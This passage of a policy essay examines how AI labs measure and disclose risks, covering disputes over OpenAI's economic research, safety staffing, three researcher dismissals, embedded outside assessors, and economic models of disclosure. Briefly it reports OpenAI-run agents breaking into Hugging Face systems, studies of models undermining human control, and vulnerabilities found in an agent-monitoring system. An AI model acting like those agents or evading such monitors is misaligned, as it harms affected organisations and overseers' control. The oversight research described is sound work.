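Other studies of practitioners, including the Ada Lovelace Institute's, report similar problems. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to put their employers' ethical principles into practice. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and they could not easily express their results in the metrics managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they depended on, and those who raised problems took a personal risk.

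*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) described decision-making that responded only to outside pressure, similar to the later remark about regulation "forcing" evaluations. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Some product teams had no process for finding unfair results in advance and learned about them from customers' complaints.

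The two oldest studies predate ChatGPT, and most of the people interviewed worked on narrower systems such as search, recommendation or prediction. Interviewees already commonly complained about incentives and weak methods, so the recent race to release chatbots can't be the only cause of either problem. The political climate and the sensitivity of energy figures look like newer concerns. Ali and colleagues' finding about reorganisations is especially relevant to OpenAI, where several disputes have followed changes to who runs a team and whom it reports to.

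### Economic research at OpenAI

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative economic findings, such as evidence on the jobs that AI might replace. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, this had led at least two employees to leave. One was Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who later joined METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that Cunningham left in September 2025 and, in a farewell message to colleagues, described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

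OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. He said the team conducts rigorous analysis to help OpenAI, policymakers and the public understand how people use AI and how it is shaping the wider economy. The analysis covers AI's benefits and any "societal impacts or disruptions" its development may bring.

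Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had also answered Cunningham's concerns in an internal message. He said he did not object to OpenAI talking about hard subjects. But he wrote that because OpenAI not only researches AI but is also the leading actor putting it into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

Kwon's message could support two different policies. OpenAI might publish a finding about job losses together with a plan to retrain workers or support them in other ways. Or it might hold the finding back until it had such a plan. It would then probably delay findings about the most serious problems longest, because those problems are the hardest to solve.

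The team's place in the company makes the complaint more plausible. Its economists had belonged to the AGI Readiness team, a group under Miles Brundage that studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for more powerful AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding that team as Brundage left. The economists moved under Chatterji, who by late 2025 reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, known for crisis management in politics and business. The researchers were outside the product teams but under an executive responsible for the company's standing with governments.

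Brundage also wrote that OpenAI was so prominent, and so many people reviewed its work from different angles, that it had become "hard for me to publish on all the topics" that mattered. Such heavy review can delay favourable as well as unfavourable work. Brundage had other reasons for leaving, including a wish to work on questions that affect the whole industry.

OpenAI's published work does not settle the dispute. *A research agenda for assessing the economic impacts of code generation models* (2022) invited outside researchers to help study how OpenAI's coding model, Codex, affected individuals, companies and society. Under Chatterji, the team reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The team was still publishing in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). In the study that article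 covered, more than 1,800 researchers used ChatGPT over the summer, and those surveyed estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI.

The eWeek and Gizmodo accounts support only the conclusion that at least one OpenAI economist believed advocacy was interfering with the research. Neither names a finished study that OpenAI refused to release, and two favourable results do not show that unfavourable ones exist. To find out which studies were never published, an outsider would need a list of all those the team began.

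### Testing time, teams and computing

Other staff left OpenAI over resources. Fortune's sources said employees had nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch in May 2024. That is enough time for many benchmarks, but not for a trial with human participants. Fortune also reported that by August 2024, about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left within a few months.

*OpenAI putting 'shiny products' above safety, says departing researcher* (Milmo, 2024) reported the best-known complaint, which came from Jan Leike. He had co-led the team responsible for controlling superhuman AI and resigned days after the launch. OpenAI had created the team to carry out the research covered by its 20% computing pledge, but Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month, the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI had never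 supplied the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

The pledge runs until July 2027, and OpenAI could still try to meet it by counting safety work elsewhere in the company. But the pledge did not provide for outside checks on what the company spent, so the main public evidence about one of the largest resource commitments any AI developer has made is a former team member's complaint and a few anonymous accounts.

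Dissolving a team does not necessarily end its work. OpenAI moved most of the AGI Readiness staff to other teams, and by 2026 it employed people to evaluate alignment, prepare safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), and work with outside evaluators. Anthropic still had a separate societal impacts team in December 2025. Spreading researchers across a company can bring them closer to its products, but it also makes them harder to count and their budget easier to cut.

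Some outside testers get less time to test models than they used to, but Anthropic has added testing time by introducing a 14-day interval before its staff can use a newly trained frontier model for research, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Because the interval comes before internal use, it can start long before a public launch.

### Three dismissals and their effect on colleagues

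Staff may also hesitate to share findings if they fear for their jobs. In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, and OpenAI asked METR to audit the incident independently. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed two researchers who worked on the investigation, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a third member of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company.

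OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct and violations of its rules on confidential information (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October it called this a "significant breach of trust" and denied that it had dismissed the three researchers for raising safety concerns. It did not publicly describe the information or the conduct, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

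In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own explanations. Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies on dealing with METR, which OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies to keep models "monitorable", so that people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. According to the letter, Balesni consulted managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and asked the IT department to end that access. Wang later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

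*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI gave the reason for his dismissal orally, never in writing, and that it was "the way I communicated with METR". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. EconoTimes, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging service, to talk with an outside safety researcher, which the letter does not mention. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved, but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

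These accounts do not show whether OpenAI punished the researchers for safety work. The researchers and OpenAI each have an interest in defending their own actions, and confidentiality rules may prevent either from giving all the details. They could even agree on most of the facts and disagree only about whether the researchers' conduct broke a rule.

Other staff could become more cautious without knowing who was right about the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if normal conduct could suddenly become grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would be "left guessing where the line is". They said that remaining staff were afraid to speak, though only those staff could confirm this. They also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would make sense even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss all three.

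### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Bringing in outside evaluators reduces the need for employees to speak up. On 12 September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". He was responding to a similar pledge from Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company.

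The most detailed public account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can work in OpenAI's offices and test a handful of models, including at least one that the company uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal evaluations and records of earlier tests. OpenAI pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI also approves the people involved and decides on requests for more access.

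Transluce controls the content of its report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other private information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI has not released. However, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

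Transluce says this access is not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who is not on the list and has an unwelcome finding would have to trust that OpenAI would not object.

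OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it has a process for giving them official statements about things they learn informally.

Apollo's pilot has already led to a dispute over its scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would spend four months examining whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. EconoTimes reported that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the work. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo's right to describe such limits has at least let the public hear about the dispute while the work continues.

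Even limited access can produce useful results. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found vulnerabilities in the version they examined. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its current system, but METR had not evaluated that claim. The new pilots also concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI has announced no comparable arrangement for outsiders to study hiring, unequal performance or long-term use.

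### Seven commitments

The interviews and disputes suggest seven institutional commitments, which are binding arrangements that keep measurement going when its results are unwelcome. Most existing examples are partial, and some are closer to promises than binding rules.

| Commitment | Failure it should prevent | Closest example | How the company can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected budget | Managers move staff or computing to products | OpenAI's 2023 computing pledge | Dissolve the team or count other work |
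| Independent reporting line | An executive who would suffer from a finding controls its release | OpenAI's board committee, which will get Transluce's full report | Reorganise the team or replace committee members |
| Minimum testing time | A launch date cuts tests short | Anthropic's 14-day interval | Change the policy or grant exceptions |
| Questions fixed in advance | Researchers drop or redefine measures after seeing the results | Transluce's published plan for its work at OpenAI | Restrict access until the questions are unanswerable |
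| Right to publish | Checking a report turns into blocking it | Transluce's control of its report to OpenAI | Demand broad redactions or end the arrangement |
| Access for outsiders | Nobody independent can check the company's claims | OpenAI's four pilots | Narrow the scope or let the pilots expire |
| Protection for staff who speak | Employees keep findings to themselves out of fear | Anthropic's 2024 promise on non-disparagement terms | Dismiss people under vague confidentiality rules |

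A company can withdraw most of these commitments without anyone else's consent. Withdrawing one would be harder if it were in a contract with an outside body, or if the company had to publish the change and the reason for it.

### What companies can reasonably object to

A protected budget can keep money in a team whose work is no longer the most important. OpenAI's safety problems in 2026 differ from the ones it planned for in 2023. To address this, the company could let its board move the money, and it could publish each year what the team requested and what it received. Those figures would have shown whether OpenAI was keeping its computing pledge.

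An independent reporting line can leave researchers too far from the products they study. They may hear about a launch late, or produce findings that engineers ignore. Ali and colleagues' interviewees depended on relationships with product teams, so moving them to a separate office could have made their work harder. Researchers should stay in daily contact with engineers, but someone else should have the power to set their pay, close their projects or stop publication. The case of OpenAI's economists shows why that person should not run public affairs either.

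A fixed testing period of, say, fourteen days would be generous for a set of benchmarks but too short for an eight-week laboratory trial. A fixed period could also delay a new version that repairs a dangerous fault. If the period begins only when a model is ready for release, it may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before the public can. A rule could therefore require a short minimum testing period before internal use, allow more time for named studies, and make an exception for urgent repairs.

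Researchers running medical trials commonly register what they will measure before they see the results. OpenAI's economists could do the same for a study of junior hiring at companies that adopt ChatGPT, registering the comparison group, the length of the study and the size of change that would matter. If they ran ten such studies and published only the five most favourable, readers would get a misleading picture even if every published result were accurate. With a public register, readers could see that the other five studies had not been published.

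Researchers can object that some of the most useful findings are unplanned, such as the signs of attachment that OpenAI noticed in early users of GPT-4o. A register should still let researchers publish such findings, labeled as unplanned so that readers know to treat them as a reason for further study.

Companies have their strongest case for restricting researchers when it comes to publication. A mistaken forecast of job losses published by OpenAI could influence governments, employers and students choosing a career. Usage data may expose private conversations, and details of a flaw may help attackers if they are released before engineers fix it. A company also has fair reasons to brief its staff and prepare a response before a difficult report appears. It would be unreasonable to ask a developer to publish everything its researchers write as soon as they finish it.

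These reasons justify checking a report and delaying it for a while, but not holding it indefinitely. Delay also makes results less useful. Reuel and colleagues found that OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 became available a year and a half after the model's release, long after customers had made their choices. A company could give itself 60 days, for example, to correct errors and remove private or dangerous details. After that, the researchers could publish, noting any disagreement. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors already include periods for responsible disclosure.

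Some restrictions cannot be justified as a way of checking what researchers publish. OpenAI does not allow Transluce to publish anything about models kept for internal use, even with sensitive details removed. Outsiders have no other way to study those models, and Apollo considers their use inside companies one of the main sources of danger. OpenAI can reasonably want to keep unreleased products secret from competitors, but it could still let Transluce describe the problems it finds without naming the model or revealing how it works.

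Giving outsiders access to an unreleased model creates security risks, because each additional person could leak information and an evaluator may work for several competing companies. Screening staff and requiring them to work on company premises, as OpenAI does, are sensible precautions. Letting evaluators speak only to approved employees is harder to defend, because it also lets the company influence which problems they hear about. An evaluator bound by confidentiality could instead speak to anyone on a relevant team and keep the names private.

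Protections for staff must still allow a company to dismiss someone who leaks user data or security details. The harder cases involve employees like Korbak, whose job was to talk to outsiders. Written rules could state what such employees may share, with whom and through which channels, and someone outside the employee's chain of command could review a dismissal. OpenAI could still enforce confidentiality, and its researchers would know in advance what they could be dismissed for.

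Companies can also use contracts to silence people after they leave. From at least 2019, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice became public in 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave the details to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. OpenAI then released most former employees from the terms. In its scaling policy that year, Anthropic promised not to use such terms in ways that would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

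Both companies' promises and California's frontier AI law depend on what counts as a safety concern. Since January 2026, the law has barred large developers from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. A researcher who warned that a model could help someone build a biological weapon would have a good claim to that protection, but an economist who found that ChatGPT was reducing the hiring of trainees probably would not.

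## Economic models of when companies test and when they stay silent

A company whose researchers are free to publish may still decide not to run a test, because a bad result could reduce sales. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly for ordinary consumer products. Their models start from the assumption that buyers notice when a company publishes nothing and will pay less as a result.

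### How silence comes to mean bad news

Suppose five developers sell chatbots to medical offices, and each knows how good its own product is. Fully informed buyers would pay 100 for the best one and 80, 60, 40 and 20 for the others. If no developer publishes anything, buyers can't tell the products apart and pay the average, 60. The two best developers then publish their test results so that they can charge full price. Buyers know that a silent developer must be one of the remaining three, whose products are worth 40 on average, so the developer whose product is worth 60 publishes as well. The average for the last two is 30, so the developer whose product is worth 40 also publishes. Only the worst developer stays silent, and buyers infer that its product is worth 20.

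Economists call this process unravelling. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) traces it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. If unravelling worked reliably, governments would not need to make companies publish what they already knew. But the argument assumes that every company has the information, publishing is free, and buyers can verify the claims and will draw the right conclusion from silence.

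*Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010), concludes that unravelling often fails in practice. For example, Maricopa County, Arizona, adopted voluntary hygiene grade cards for restaurants in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade being posted online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, but among those with an A, the better ones posted less often. Bederson and colleagues think some of the best restaurants stayed silent to show they had nothing to prove. A famous AI developer might leave out an ordinary benchmark result for the same reason, so its silence is harder to interpret than a newcomer's.

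### What keeps companies silent

The simplest reason to stay silent is that publishing costs money. Suppose each of the five chatbot developers must spend 15 on lawyers and an outside laboratory before buyers will believe its results. The developer worth 60 still publishes, because it keeps 45 instead of the 40 it would get by staying silent. The developer worth 40 would keep only 25 if it published, so it stays silent with the worst developer and sells for 30. If publishing cost 25, three of the five would stay silent. For AI developers, the biggest drawback of publishing may be what rivals learn from it.

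Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that a company with a good product may stay silent even when publishing is free, if products have several attributes and buyers' tastes vary. A Nigerian bank and an American software company would read the same table of chatbot scores differently, so a developer can't assume that a good average score will please both.

Buyers may also not be suspicious enough of silence. In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some players had private information and chose whether to reveal it to others. They revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the other players trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2006) finds that even a small share of buyers who always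 assume a product is safe raises profits on both safer and less safe products and gives companies less reason to disclose.

People also misjudge AI systems of unknown quality. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let participants hand decisions, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to one of ten AI systems. With no information about each system, participants used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were, and they learned little over ten rounds. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Even participants who saw both measures delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The experimenters decided what to reveal, so the study doesn't show how people react when a company chooses to hide something.

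Companies can also choose tests that reveal little. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) concludes that when sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a regulator could improve on this by raising the standard for a pass. An AI developer that reports only that its model stayed below a danger threshold has published a pass/fail result, and readers cannot tell whether the model was far below the threshold or just under it.

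### Deciding whether to run the test

In the models so far, each company knows the quality of its own product. But an AI developer often has to pay to find out, and it can guess how buyers will react before paying. Suppose a system is safe with probability 0.8. Buyers will pay 100 for a system they know is safe and 40 for one they know is flawed. For a system they know nobody has tested, they will pay the average, 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. A test costs 5 and always gives the right answer.

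| Situation | Price if silent | Average return from testing | What companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule requires companies to publish any test results | 88 | 83 | None of them test |
| Publishing is voluntary and every company can test | 40 | 83 | All of them test, so silence reveals a flaw |
| Publishing is voluntary and half of companies cannot test | 80 | 91 | Those that can test do so, and hide any flaws |

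If companies must publish their results, testing brings in 88 on average but costs 5, leaving 83. A company does better by not testing, and buyers don't treat its silence as a bad sign because they know it has no results to report.

If publishing is voluntary, a company can test its system, announce a good result and hide a bad one. Suppose that no company tests at first and buyers pay 88 for a system with no published result. A single company that tested would earn 100 if its system were safe and could still sell it for 88 if it were flawed, for an average of 92.6 after paying 5 for the test. Other companies would therefore start testing too. Once buyers expect every company to test, they treat silence as proof of a flaw and pay only 40, so no company can gain by skipping the test. All the companies then test and earn an average of 83. They would have been better off under the rule that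 required publication, because none of them would have spent 5 on testing.

The third case is probably the most realistic. Half of the companies cannot test, perhaps because they lack staff or a workable method, and buyers don't know which ones. Of every ten companies, five are silent because they have no result, four announce that their systems are safe, and one hides a flaw. The six silent companies' systems are worth an average of (5 × 88 + 1 × 40) ÷ 6 = 80. The company with the flaw therefore gets 80 instead of 40, while each untested company gets 8 less than its system is worth on average.

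A company that stays silent gets a lower price when fewer companies are unable to test. The price would be about 57 if a tenth of companies could not test, and about 87 if nine-tenths could not. Buyers therefore have good reason to be suspicious when a leading AI developer leaves out an ordinary benchmark, and less reason when the missing study is a long and expensive laboratory trial.

It also matters whether outsiders can see that a test took place. If they could, an untested company would sell for 88, a company that tested and published nothing would sell for 40, and testing would again return only 83. The public register suggested for OpenAI's economists could make tests visible in this way, but a company that expected bad news might then never start a study. The register would work better for studies the company had already committed to running.

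### Polinsky and Shavell's case for voluntary disclosure

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), the published version of the 2006 paper, is the most influential treatment of this problem. In their model, each company sells a different product that may harm its buyers. The company does not know the expected harm, h, but can learn it at a cost, k, which varies between companies. Buyers know how harm varies across products, but they do not know the harm from a particular product, what it would cost the company to learn it, or whether the company has done so.

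If disclosure is voluntary, a company that has learned its product's harm, h, publishes it only when h is lower than the harm buyers would expect from a silent company. Buyers expect more harm from silent companies than from the average product, because some of those companies are hiding bad results. But unravelling stops before every company that has tested discloses, because buyers can't distinguish silent companies that know about moderate or serious harm from those that never tested.

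Polinsky and Shavell find that more companies test when disclosure is voluntary, although buyers then hear only the favourable results. A company that tests can hide a bad result, and one that never tests is worse off because buyers suspect it of hiding something. Mandatory disclosure removes both of these incentives to test.

The worked example exaggerates this effect. The mandatory rule stopped testing altogether there because the example assumed that a company sells one system at whatever price the buyer will pay. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company that learns its product is safer or riskier can change its price and how much it sells. The information is then worth something to the company even if it must be published, so companies with cheap tests will run them.

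For example, suppose production is free and the highest price at which a company can sell q units is 20 − q − h, where h is the harm per unit that buyers expect. The company's best profit is then (20 − h)² ÷ 4. If the harm is 0 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2, buyers of an untested product expect a harm of 2, and the company earns 18² ÷ 4 = 81. A company that tests and publishes the result earns 100 if the harm is 0 and 25 if it is 10, or 85 on average, so it would pay up to 4 for the test. The information is worth up to 8 to society, because buyers also benefit when they can match their purchases to the risk. Polinsky and Shavell prove that when demand is linear, as it is here, the company's gain under mandatory disclosure is always half of society's.

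If the test costs 5, a company that has to publish the result won't run it. With no testing, the total benefit to buyers and companies, minus harm and testing costs, is 121.5 per company. Voluntary disclosure raises this total to 122.5 if every company can test, because buyers can then infer flaws from silence. If half of the companies cannot test, voluntary disclosure lowers the total to 120. Buyers suspect untested companies of hiding flaws and buy less from them, and the gain from other companies publishing good results is smaller than this loss plus the cost of testing. Polinsky and Shavell also conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, and say they found no simple way to describe when each is better.

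In their working paper, Polinsky and Shavell compare their results with earlier ones that differ. Matthews and Postlewaite assumed in 1985 that testing was free, so companies in their model always tested and disclosed. In Shavell's 1994 model, mandatory disclosure was always better because sellers captured the whole value of the information and so tested as much as was best for society. The case for voluntary disclosure therefore depends on testing being costly and on companies capturing only part of its value.

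The choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure also depends on what the government can find out. Polinsky and Shavell assume that officials can discover whether a company has a result, since they can demand documents and take testimony under oath, while buyers and private auditors cannot. If officials could not discover this, companies could ignore a mandatory disclosure rule. If officials could also choose the tests, they could require both testing and publication, which would remove the main argument for voluntary disclosure.

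### What changes when companies are liable

Polinsky and Shavell then add legal liability. Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. In their model, companies avoid liability by taking exactly the required care when they make the product. Buyers still bear the loss from any harm, so the earlier results hold and voluntary disclosure still leads to more testing.

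Under strict liability, a company pays for all harm however careful it was. Buyers expect full compensation, so the risk of flaws doesn't lower what they will pay. In the first example, they would pay 100 for any system, and the company would owe 60 whenever the system proved flawed. Publishing a test result would not change the price, so the company would have no reason to hide it. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure therefore lead to the same amount of testing. Companies still gain from testing because knowing the likely damages helps them set a price.

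Buyers may still need information if they can protect themselves, for example by not asking a chatbot about drug doses in a language it handles badly. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that in such cases a company under strict liability would want to publish even bad news, provided that careless users lose their right to compensation. Warnings would reduce the damages the company had to pay and spare customers from taking precautions against every possible fault.

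The negligence result leaves out the risk that a written finding will become evidence. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company chooses its level of care before it learns h, and the court never asks what it knew. To see what could happen when a court does ask, suppose half of companies cannot test, publishing is voluntary, and any company that hides a known flaw faces an expected fine of 50. Hiding the flaw is now worse than publishing it and selling for 40. Since no company hides a flaw, a silent company must be one that has not tested, and it sells for 88 again. Testing returns only 83, so a fine meant to punish concealment leads companies to stop testing.

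A court can reduce this problem by also holding companies responsible for what they should have known. If a company that skipped a test it could have run faces the same fine when its system turns out to be flawed, skipping the test returns 88 − 0.2 × 50 = 78. Testing and publishing returns 83, so the company tests. Deciding which tests a company should have run is difficult. A court could reasonably expect a ten-group comparison of error rates from OpenAI but not from a start-up with five employees.

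Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, study how to get companies to investigate a product's safety enough before launch. They begin with a 2019 California judgment against a paint maker over dangers that it knew or should have known about. In their model, a company gathers evidence gradually, then launches or abandons its product. It pays a penalty only if the product causes damage, and the penalty is capped. If the cap is smaller relative to the company's profit than the full damage is relative to society's benefit, the company investigates too little, even if the regulator always charges the maximum. They show that a penalty that shrinks as the company gathers stronger evidence of safety can lead to more investigation than a fixed one. Under such a rule, an AI developer that had tested thoroughly would pay less after an accident, so its lawyers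 would have a reason to want good records.

*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that the risk of being sued for withholding bad news also leads companies to disclose less good news, probably because investors start to assume that a silent company has nothing bad to report. The paper argues that stricter law may still be an efficient way to get more information to investors.

Friehe and Schulte's *Mandatory vs. voluntary disclosure of product risk information* (2026) revisits Polinsky and Shavell's question of how mandatory and voluntary disclosure affect companies' decisions to test. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that each company's risk was independent of the others', but Friehe and Schulte also consider correlated risks. Correlation is likely to matter for AI because many AI products run on the same few underlying models. If a company tests one of these products and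 publishes a flaw, the prices of its competitors' products may fall too, and competitors may save money by waiting for somebody else to test.

### Harm to outsiders, limited money and repairs

Polinsky and Shavell also assume that any harm falls on the buyer. This assumption fits some AI systems poorly. Police forces buy facial recognition software, for example, but members of the public are stopped when it makes a mistake. If buyers would pay 100 with or without the flaw, a developer without liability would gain nothing from testing and lose nothing by publishing the results. Neither rule would encourage testing unless the public, a regulator or the courts made the buyer care. Strict liability could create that pressure, but only if the people harmed could identify the cause and sue.

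Victims must also be able to collect damages. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) examines people and companies that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. They may rationally buy less than full insurance, or none, because part of the premium covers damages they could never have paid. For someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover, that part is seven-tenths. Those who do buy insurance may become less careful unless the insurer can monitor them. A small AI company might be unable to pay after one serious accident, and even the largest developers could not pay for a catastrophe. A survey of the field, *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), sets aside harm to non-consumers, liability insurance and inability to pay, so the standard results are least reliable for the risks that worry AI safety researchers most.

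The most important omission from these models for AI may be that a company can use a test to fix its product. Suppose the company in the first example can repair a flaw for 25 and then sell the system as safe. If it has to publish its results, testing now returns 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 75 − 5 = 90, compared with 88 without testing. The company therefore tests and repairs any flaw it finds, so the mandatory rule no longer discourages testing.

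Voluntary disclosure can even lead to fewer repairs. If half of companies cannot test, a company that finds a flaw can stay silent and sell for 80, but would keep only 75 after repairing it, so it hides the flaw. Strict liability would encourage the company to make the repair, because it would otherwise owe 60 in damages, but this would not work if the company had only 20 to pay them with.

AI developers can often repair flaws by retraining a model, adding a filter or changing its instructions, as Anthropic did for conversations about suicide and self-harm. A disclosure rule is therefore unlikely to stop developers from looking for flaws they can fix cheaply. It could do more to discourage research into problems they don't know how to fix, such as any fall in the hiring of trainees caused by their products.

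### A warning that a rival can read

All of these models concern what buyers learn. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) also considers what a competitor learns. A laboratory that warns the public about a dangerous ability in its model may also reveal how far its research has advanced. A rival that suspects it is falling behind may then speed up its own work, which reduces the laboratory's lead and can make an accident more likely.

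Ding's motivating example is Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix their systems. Anyone who believed the warning also learned that Anthropic had built a model that could find such vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gave selected security workers access to its own models.

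That timing does not show that the warning changed OpenAI's plans. Its access programme had been running since February, and expanding it may have helped defenders without speeding up research. Anthropic had also published summaries of the model's test scores, so OpenAI did not need to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning. Ding gives a clearer example of a company reacting to signs of progress elsewhere. OpenAI has said it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough.

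In Ding's model, the laboratory has already found verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability. The laboratory may be advanced (H) or less advanced (L), and its rival doesn't know which. Ding isolates the effect of the warning by assuming that it proves the danger but contains no direct information about the laboratory's progress. The following values give a simple case.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
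|---|---|---|
| q | Probability that a laboratory with such evidence is advanced | 0.6 |
| u | Probability of facing an advanced laboratory at which the rival is willing to accelerate | 0.5 |
| K_H | An advanced laboratory's loss if the rival accelerates | 4 |
| K_L | A less advanced laboratory's loss if the rival accelerates | 2 |
| b | The laboratory's benefit from warning, before costs | 4 |
| k | The laboratory's cost of preparing the warning | Anywhere from 0 to C, with equal probability |
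| C | The highest possible cost of preparing a warning | 10 |
| x | Probability that the rival accelerates after a warning | 0.5 |
| z_H | Probability that an advanced laboratory warns | 0.2 |
| z_L | Probability that a less advanced laboratory warns | 0.3 |

The benefit b includes any outside reward for reporting and a lower risk of an accident that would hurt the laboratory. The threshold u depends on how much the rival could gain by catching up, how much hurrying would cost it, and how much extra accident risk it would face. An advanced laboratory loses more from a race because its lead is more valuable.

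The last three values in the table follow from the others. A laboratory warns if its benefit exceeds its cost plus the loss it expects from the rival's response. Since costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, an advanced laboratory warns with probability (4 − 4x) ÷ 10 and a less advanced one with probability (4 − 2x) ÷ 10.

If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would warn with probability 0.4. A warning would then have a 60% chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, which is enough to make the rival accelerate. But if the rival always accelerated, advanced laboratories would never warn, so every warning would come from a less advanced laboratory and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. In the only stable outcome, the rival accelerates some of the time and is indifferent between accelerating and not accelerating.

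Ding finds that point by calculating b†, the benefit at which the rival would accelerate after every warning:

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) ÷ (q − u) = 4 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 ÷ 0.1 = 8

The rival accelerates with probability x = b ÷ b† = 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Advanced laboratories therefore warn with probability 0.2 and less advanced ones with probability 0.3. Because 60% of the laboratories are advanced, each kind produces the same number of warnings (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12). A rival that sees a warning therefore has a 50% chance of facing an advanced laboratory, which is exactly its threshold.

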